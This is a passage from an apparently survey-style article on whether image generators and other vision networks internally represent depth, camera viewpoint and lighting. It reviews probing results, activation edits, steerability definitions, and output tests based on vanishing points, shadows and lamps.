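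Sanghavi's other intervention is more informative, because its effect has to pass through the network. He took 20 pairs of photographs with very different depths and replaced one photograph's component along the depth direction with the other's. After an edit in the middle layers, 76 per cent of the effect on the depth reading remained one layer later, but after an edit in the early layers, less than 5 per cent remained two layers later. The network apparently recomputes depth from other information, so removing it from one layer may have little lasting effect. These results also rely on depth probes and do not show whether the classifier needs depth to name objects.

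An image generator predicts noise in the way a language model predicts words. Researchers could erase the depth directions from the self-attention layers, run the network on noisy photographs and measure how much worse its noise estimates get than when random directions are erased. They could also have the altered network generate complete pictures and check whether objects still have sensible sizes and overlaps. Running MiDaS on these pictures would not be enough, because MiDaS produces a depth map for any picture.

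If erasing the depth information did no harm, the U-Net's direct connections from encoder to decoder might have replaced it. If erasure did do harm, the cause might be the loss of a correlate such as height in the frame. Elazar and colleagues' control suggests checking this by giving back only the position of each cell. If that repaired the damage, the network had not been relying on the rest of the depth information.

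### Which controls would be decisive

The most important missing test would change depth while leaving the layout alone. For example, if a generated picture shows a vase partly hidden behind a bowl, researchers could edit the activations so that the depth probe's output places the vase in front of the bowl, while leaving the region of overlap out of the target depth map. If the generator uses depth, it should redraw the overlap so that the vase covers the bowl. Neither the target's outline nor a general "blurred background" direction would determine that result.

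A convincing intervention would combine this test with controls for the other explanations:

| Control | Result that would support use of depth |
|---|---|
| An edit of the same size and outline in a random direction | The depth does not follow the target |
| An edit with a probe fitted to another property or to other pictures' depth maps | The depth does not follow the target |
| Guidance towards the same target with a noise-adapted MiDaS | The probe's edit changes other cues, such as overlap and shadow, more consistently |
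| Copying all activations from a run that has the target depth | The full copy has at least as much effect as the probe's edit |
| Erasing depth, compared with removing random directions | Denoising suffers clearly more from erasing depth, and restoring position alone does not repair it |

A second depth estimator or human judges should score the pictures, not MiDaS alone.

The random-direction control is the easiest to run, because it would only require changing the weight vector in Chen and colleagues' procedure. If a random direction did not move objects, their layout result would be solid evidence that the generator uses the information the layout probe reads. Their depth result would still need the test with overlapping objects, since a shift in the depth map could reflect a change in either distance or position.

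## Tests that image cues alone do not pass

Chen and colleagues shifted depth maps across the frame, but a generator could follow such a shift by tracking only where shapes lie in the image. To distinguish a model of the scene from tracking of the image, researchers in some newer experiments choose a property of the scene and test pictures in which simple decoders cannot recover it from visible cues. They then check whether the property can still be read from the network's activations.

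When a level camera views a flat floor, a probe that reads only the image row number gets the floor's inverse depth right. A probe on the activations may score just as well on those pictures, but equal scores can't show whether the activations encode anything beyond the row. If the camera tilts, the row-number probe gives wrong distances, so an activation probe that stays accurate must be using more than the row. The comparison is fair only if the cue-only probe matches the activation probe on familiar pictures before it fails on unfamiliar ones.

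### Two spheres that stay on the same pixels

Ding designed the two-sphere scenes for a test that image cues alone would not pass. The tested property is the viewing direction, the horizontal angle $\alpha$ from which the camera looks at the spheres. As the camera circles them, the renderer chooses a separate focal length and orientation for each view to keep the spheres' centres on the same two pixels. Moving the camera still changes the spheres' apparent sizes, their shading and shadows, and the look of the chequered floor.

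The 48 scenes differ in the size and spacing of the spheres. Ding fitted the readouts on 33 scenes, used 7 to choose the layer and noise level, and tested on the remaining 8. Each readout is a linear map that predicts $\cos\alpha$ and $\sin\alpha$ from the average activations in a small square inside each sphere. Predicting these two numbers avoids a jump between 359° and 0°, which are almost the same direction.

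The competing decoders used measurements of the picture instead of activations. The linear decoders used the position and area of each sphere's outline, with or without the area, offset and shape of its shadow. A small neural network used all of these measurements.

The training cameras moved on six circles that, seen from above, pass through both spheres. The test cameras moved on four ellipses around the pair, and parts of these lie far from any training camera. Distances are measured in units of the distance between the spheres. A test view is within the training range if the nearest training camera is less than 0.25 away, and outside it if that camera is at least 0.5 away. The table gives the average error in degrees on the test scenes, where guessing would give 90.

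| Decoder | Learned to generate images? | Within the training range | Outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | yes | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | yes | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| DiT-XL/2 | yes | 4.4 | 8.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | yes | 6.5 | 22.3 |
| MAE | no | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| DINOv2 | no | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| SigLIP | no | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| CLIP | no | 2.6 | 8.0 |
| Outlines, linear | – | 9.3 | 101.6 |
| Outlines and shadows, neural network | – | 2.4 | 63.4 |

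Within the range, the neural network matched the best models, so accuracy there cannot show that a model encodes more than a few measurements of the image. Outside the range, the network's error rose to 63.4° and the linear decoders did worse than guessing, while seven of the eight models stayed between 6 and 8°. A linear readout of each model's input embedding also failed there, with errors of 73 to 98°. The models' processing had therefore put the direction into a form that a linear map could decode at new camera positions.

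The geometric decoders probably failed because the same layout produces different image cues at different distances. A sphere 2 metres away looks twice as wide as one of the same size 4 metres away. At 6 and 8 metres, the nearer sphere looks only a third wider, though the gap between them is the same. A decoder that learned to infer direction from size ratios at close range will misread the same direction from farther away.

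The picture contains the answer despite this failure. DINOv2 receives only the picture, and a linear map on its activations gives the direction to within 7°, so the visible cues must determine it at least that closely. The test shows that a decoder fitted to a few measurements in 33 scenes does not extrapolate. Each of the seven successful models, together with its linear readout, is a decoder of the same picture that does.

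The middle rows matter most for the comparison version of the objection. Four networks that were not trained to generate images passed the test, and the only model that clearly fell behind was a generator. CLIP also passed, although a CLIP transformer had done badly on full depth maps. One angle per picture is a coarser target than a distance for every pixel.

### Where the result stops holding

Ding points out that the extrapolation concerns the probe and not the pretrained model. A view that is new to the readout may resemble many photographs in the model's training data. All the main scenes are also simple renderings, so Ding repeated the test with other lights, floors and shapes, and with scanned household objects. The errors outside the training range, in degrees, were:

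| Scenes | PixArt-α | DINOv2 | Neural network on outlines and shadows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres | 6.5 | 6.8 | 63.4 |
| Spheres, lighting varies between scenes | 8.1 | 6.9 | 67.5 |
| Spheres, floor varies between scenes | 39.8 | 16.7 | 63.4 |
| Cylinders | 67.8 | 54.6 | 86.5 |
| Cubes lined up with the pair | 34.3 | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Scanned household objects | 94.4 | 47.5 | 42.2 |

The readouts still worked when the lighting changed but mostly failed on cylinders and on cubes lined up with the pair. How much of a cylinder's top is visible depends on the camera's elevation as well as its direction. Every view outside the training range also had an elevation that no training view from a similar direction had. The readouts may have learned a cue that was reliable for the training cameras but misleading elsewhere, which is the fault the test was meant to expose in the geometric decoders. Ding's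 data cannot separate the effect of elevation from the effect of being outside the training range.

For scanned objects, the neural network on outlines and shadows was too weak a baseline for a useful comparison, since it erred by 49° even within the range. Outside the range, the readouts of PixArt-α and Stable Diffusion 3 erred by more than 90°. Stable Diffusion 1.5 did best of all the models, with an error of 14°, followed by MAE with 22°. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is closely related to the version that Chen and colleagues probed, so this is some evidence that their generator encodes viewpoint for real objects. However, there were only eight test scenes, and the other generators did not show the same result.

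Ding's controls include shuffled labels, which removed the signal completely, but not networks with random weights.

### Weak decodability, strong decodability and steerability

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) give names to the differences between such results in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*. They studied a vision-language-action model, a network that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction such as "pick up the red mug". Their example is a probe for the height of the object named in the instruction.

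A property is *weakly decodable* if a probe predicts it on new data of the same kind as the training data. If the target was a red mug in every training example, a probe for the target's height passes this test even if it always outputs the mug's height.

A property is *strongly decodable* if a probe that reads it stays correct, without refitting, when the inputs that the property depends on change. For example, if the instruction changes from naming a mug to naming a blue bowl and the image stays the same, the probe should output the bowl's height. It fails if it still outputs the mug's height.

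*Steerability* concerns the network's behaviour. Let $w$ be the probe's weights, $z$ the activations for an input $x$, and $\zeta$ the property. For a changed input $x'$, the researcher edits the activations to

$$\tilde z = z + \frac{\zeta(x') - \zeta(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

so that the probe's reading moves from $\zeta(x)$ to approximately $\zeta(x')$. The property is steerable if the network then acts as it would have acted on the real $x'$. This is stricter than Chen and colleagues' intervention, which checked whether the picture moved towards a target but had no real counterpart to compare it with.

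Bhardwaj and colleagues used a linear probe to predict task progress, the share of a task still to be completed, in the robot model $\pi_{0.5}$. The probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.95. Its output barely changed when they swapped the instruction, for example from putting a pear on a plate to putting an apple there, so it was probably reading progress from the images alone.

They then trained another probe, on a later layer, with examples of swapped instructions labelled as no progress. This probe's output changed with the instruction, but its $R^2$ fell to 0.33. They count this as strong decodability, though their definition requires a probe to pass without retraining, and this one was trained on the kind of change used to test it. The robot model also largely ignored swapped instructions, and still reached for the original fruit in all ten trials, so the first probe may have described the robot's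 actual behaviour well.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tried to steer the model by editing its first layer to signal that the task was a fifth further along. Probes on later layers showed no change, and the robot's actions did not become more like those from later in the task. The researchers tested only one direction, at one layer and one strength.

By these definitions, Chen and colleagues' scores show weak decodability, because their test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures. Ding's results also show weak decodability within the training range, but outside it they meet the stronger standard for spheres, though not for cylinders. A comparable test for depth would fit the probe to pictures from level cameras, apply it without refitting to pictures from tilted ones, and compare it with a row-number probe.

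### Editing the viewing direction

Ding also tested steerability, in the generator PixArt-α. The first step was to find what to edit. For each camera path, Ding subtracted the average activations, leaving only the part $\tilde h$ that changes with the view, and fitted

$$\tilde h(\alpha) \approx W \begin{bmatrix} \cos\alpha \\ \sin\alpha \end{bmatrix}$$

with one matrix $W$ for all scenes. The two columns of $W$ span a plane in the space of activations. Within this plane, the activations trace a circle as the camera moves around the pair. In the seventh of PixArt-α's 28 processing blocks, the plane explained 71 per cent of the variation in the difference between the two spheres' activations on new scenes. A plane fitted to one sphere's activations alone explained 5 per cent, so the encoding concerns the relation between the spheres.

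Ding notes that any property that varies smoothly around a circle gives a plane within a single scene. The substantial finding is that one plane fits many scenes. This did not hold for the scanned objects, where each pair had its own plane and no plane was shared.

Erasing the plane in the seventh block raised the error of the direction decoded from the next block from 7° to 37°, and at the last block the error was still about twice its normal size. As a control, Ding erased six other directions in the activations that carried at least as much variation. This disturbed the generator's noise prediction almost four times as much but left the decoded direction nearly intact. Later blocks therefore get much of their readable information about direction from this plane, so the network does use the plane internally, at least in this sense.

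Ding ran the deterministic generation process backwards on 16 finished renderings to find noisy latents from which PixArt-α would reproduce them. Eight were reproduced faithfully, and Ding used those for the experiment. During generation, Ding set the position in the plane to a direction 90 or 180° away from the original, in the third to thirteenth blocks and at every denoising step. The view turned by at most 7°, but the spheres' material, the shadows and the floor texture changed.

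The sizes of the spheres confirm this. For a requested turn of 90°, the ratio between the two spheres' areas changed by a factor of about 2.6 in the true renderings, but by about 7 per cent, and in the wrong direction, in the edited pictures.

Ding tried to change the viewpoint with guidance, using the gradient of a readout to push the latent towards a new direction at each step. With strong guidance the readout came within 10° of the target, but the picture kept its viewpoint and the spheres changed colour. The readout takes its activations only from the spheres, so 42 per cent of the gradient fell on them, although they cover 5 per cent of the latent. Changing the spheres' colour was an easier way to change the readout than redrawing the floor and shadows from a new angle.

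These results support the use version of the objection for direction. A linear probe could decode direction and extrapolated to new cameras, and direction affected later blocks, but changing it did not change the view. However, Ding edited only the squares inside the spheres, whereas Chen and colleagues edited the whole grid. A camera's position affects every part of a picture, so the generator may encode viewpoint in the activations of the floor and background, which Ding did not edit.

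### Does a generated picture have one camera?

Some researchers test the generated pictures instead of the activations. In a photograph, parallel lines in the scene, such as the edges of floor tiles, meet at a single vanishing point, and all shadows cast by one lamp are consistent with a single position for that lamp. A generator that drew each part of a picture using only local patterns would often break these rules.

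*Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (2023) looked for errors in projective geometry with three classifiers that judged whether a picture was generated. One used only the outlines of objects and their shadows, one used only straight line segments, and one used only perspective fields, which describe the camera's orientation across the picture. None received the pixels. The paper concluded that the generators of the time did not follow projective geometry. *ControlVP* (2025) still described inconsistent vanishing points as a prominent fault of text-to-image models, especially in pictures of buildings, and proposed a method to correct them.

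The latest image editors, which change a photograph according to an instruction, do much better on a more exact test. Rückerl (2026), in *The Camera Inside the Editor*, asked editors to cover the floor of a picture with a chequerboard and calculated from the painted tiles which camera the editor had assumed. The two sets of tile edges give two vanishing points, $v_1$ and $v_2$. Since the edges are perpendicular in the scene, the focal length $f$ in pixels follows from

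$$f^2 = -\,v_1 \cdot v_2$$

with positions measured from the centre of the picture. Suppose one vanishing point lies 600 pixels to the left, the other 500 pixels to the right, and both 50 pixels above the centre. Then $f^2 = 600 \times 500 - 50 \times 50 = 297{,}500$, so $f$ is about 545 pixels. The horizon runs through both points, and its height shows that the camera looks down by about 5°.

On 120 renderings with known cameras, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 painted tile edges that pointed to their vanishing points with a median error of 0.26°. The camera calculated from these edges was off by 0.8° in vertical tilt and 6 per cent in focal length. Rückerl also replaced the original floors with plain grey. In the two scenes where this left no lines on the floor, accuracy did not measurably fall, so the editor had not simply copied the perspective of the old floor.

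The image editors' assumed camera is biased towards an ordinary one. When the true camera was rolled sideways by 12°, Qwen painted the floor as if the roll were 8.5°, and it painted an 85 mm view as if the lens were about 58 mm. FLUX.1 Kontext and LongCat-Image-Edit were far more biased, and on cropped real photographs FLUX.1 Kontext used nearly the same focal length whatever the crop. When Rückerl gave editors a blank grey image and asked for a room with a chequered floor, they painted the room as if seen by a level camera with a lens of roughly 23 to 36 mm.

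This is good evidence that Qwen coordinates its drawing across the whole picture, because tile edges far apart must converge on the same point, often outside the frame. Local image cues would not produce that. The test bears more directly than a probing score on whether the model uses scene geometry, since the perspective is part of what the editor draws. But it treats the editor as a black box, so it does not show which activations encode the camera or whether a linear probe would find them.

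Generators show no clear advantage over other networks in this comparison. On the renderings, GeoCalib, a network that estimates a photograph's camera angle and focal length but does not generate images, was less accurate than Qwen's chequerboards for tilt but more accurate for roll. On real photographs, GeoCalib was also more accurate for focal length.

### Does it have one light?

Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did the Light Come From?*, removed an object's shadow from 458 real scenes and asked vision-language models whether it should fall to the left, downwards or to the right. The models had to infer the answer from the rest of the picture, such as other shadows or the sky. Nineteen open models averaged 35.6 per cent, where guessing would score 33.3. The best model overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 50.8, and people scored 85.7.

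Morita and colleagues then had the image editor FLUX.1 Kontext draw the missing shadow without telling it the direction. Three annotators judged that the shadow fell in the right direction in 85.9 per cent of scenes. Morita and colleagues conclude that learning to produce images teaches a model about light in a way that learning to describe images does not.

That would count against the comparison version, but the tasks were not equivalent, since one model had to draw and the others had to answer in words. When Rückerl asked the image editors Qwen and FLUX.1 Kontext to draw the horizon, both drew a line halfway up the picture, regardless of where the true horizon was. So a model can paint consistently with a horizon that it fails to draw when asked. The vision-language models may likewise carry information about light that their answers do not use. A fair comparison would fit the same probe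 to the activations of both kinds of model.

Finer measurements of light show larger errors. *Shedding Light* (Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 generators released over four years. Each generator painted grey spheres into photographs of rooms lit by a flash from a known direction, and the researchers estimated the light's direction from the shading on each sphere. The median error ranged from 11° for FLUX.1 Fill, released in 2024, to 35° for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Newer generators were not clearly more accurate. The generators tended to light the spheres from the front, and they did worst when the light came from above and behind.

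Still, most of the generators did more than apply one average light to the whole picture. Each photograph had room for two spheres, and the light reached them from slightly different directions. For 12 of the 16 generators, the median difference in light direction between the two painted spheres was within 5° of the real difference. Giroux and colleagues suggest that developers train for pleasing pictures and that accurate light is a by-product. In earlier studies, people noticed errors in light direction in real scenes only when they reached roughly 30 to 40°, so training on human preferences would do little to correct most of these mistakes.

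*Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?* (Küchler, Feiden and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 pairs of indoor photographs that differ only in whether a lamp is on. The researchers asked six image editors to switch the lamp on or off, then compared each pixel's change in brightness with the real change, allowing for differences in overall exposure and lamp colour. Google's Nano Banana Pro came closest, with an error about a third as large as GPT Image 1.5's when turning the lamp on. Every editor's error grew where the lamp's light was weaker, as it tends to be far from the lamp. In one picture, Nano Banana 2 gave a flying dove a new shadow on the wall.

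The lamp test comes closer to testing depth than the chequerboard does, because which surfaces the light reaches depends on their distance and on what stands in between. To get the shadows right from learned two-dimensional patterns alone, an editor would need patterns that cover the positions of the lamp, the object and the wall together, and it is hard to say how those would differ from a partial model of the scene.

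None of these output tests identifies the activations responsible, and Ding's edits to particular activations did not turn the camera. Rückerl's chequerboard could test such edits, because it measures the camera in any picture with a visible floor. While an image editor paints the board, a researcher could edit the decoded camera across the editor's whole grid of activations. If the vanishing points moved as the edit specified, and an equally large edit in a random direction did not move them, the editor would be using the decoded camera to draw.
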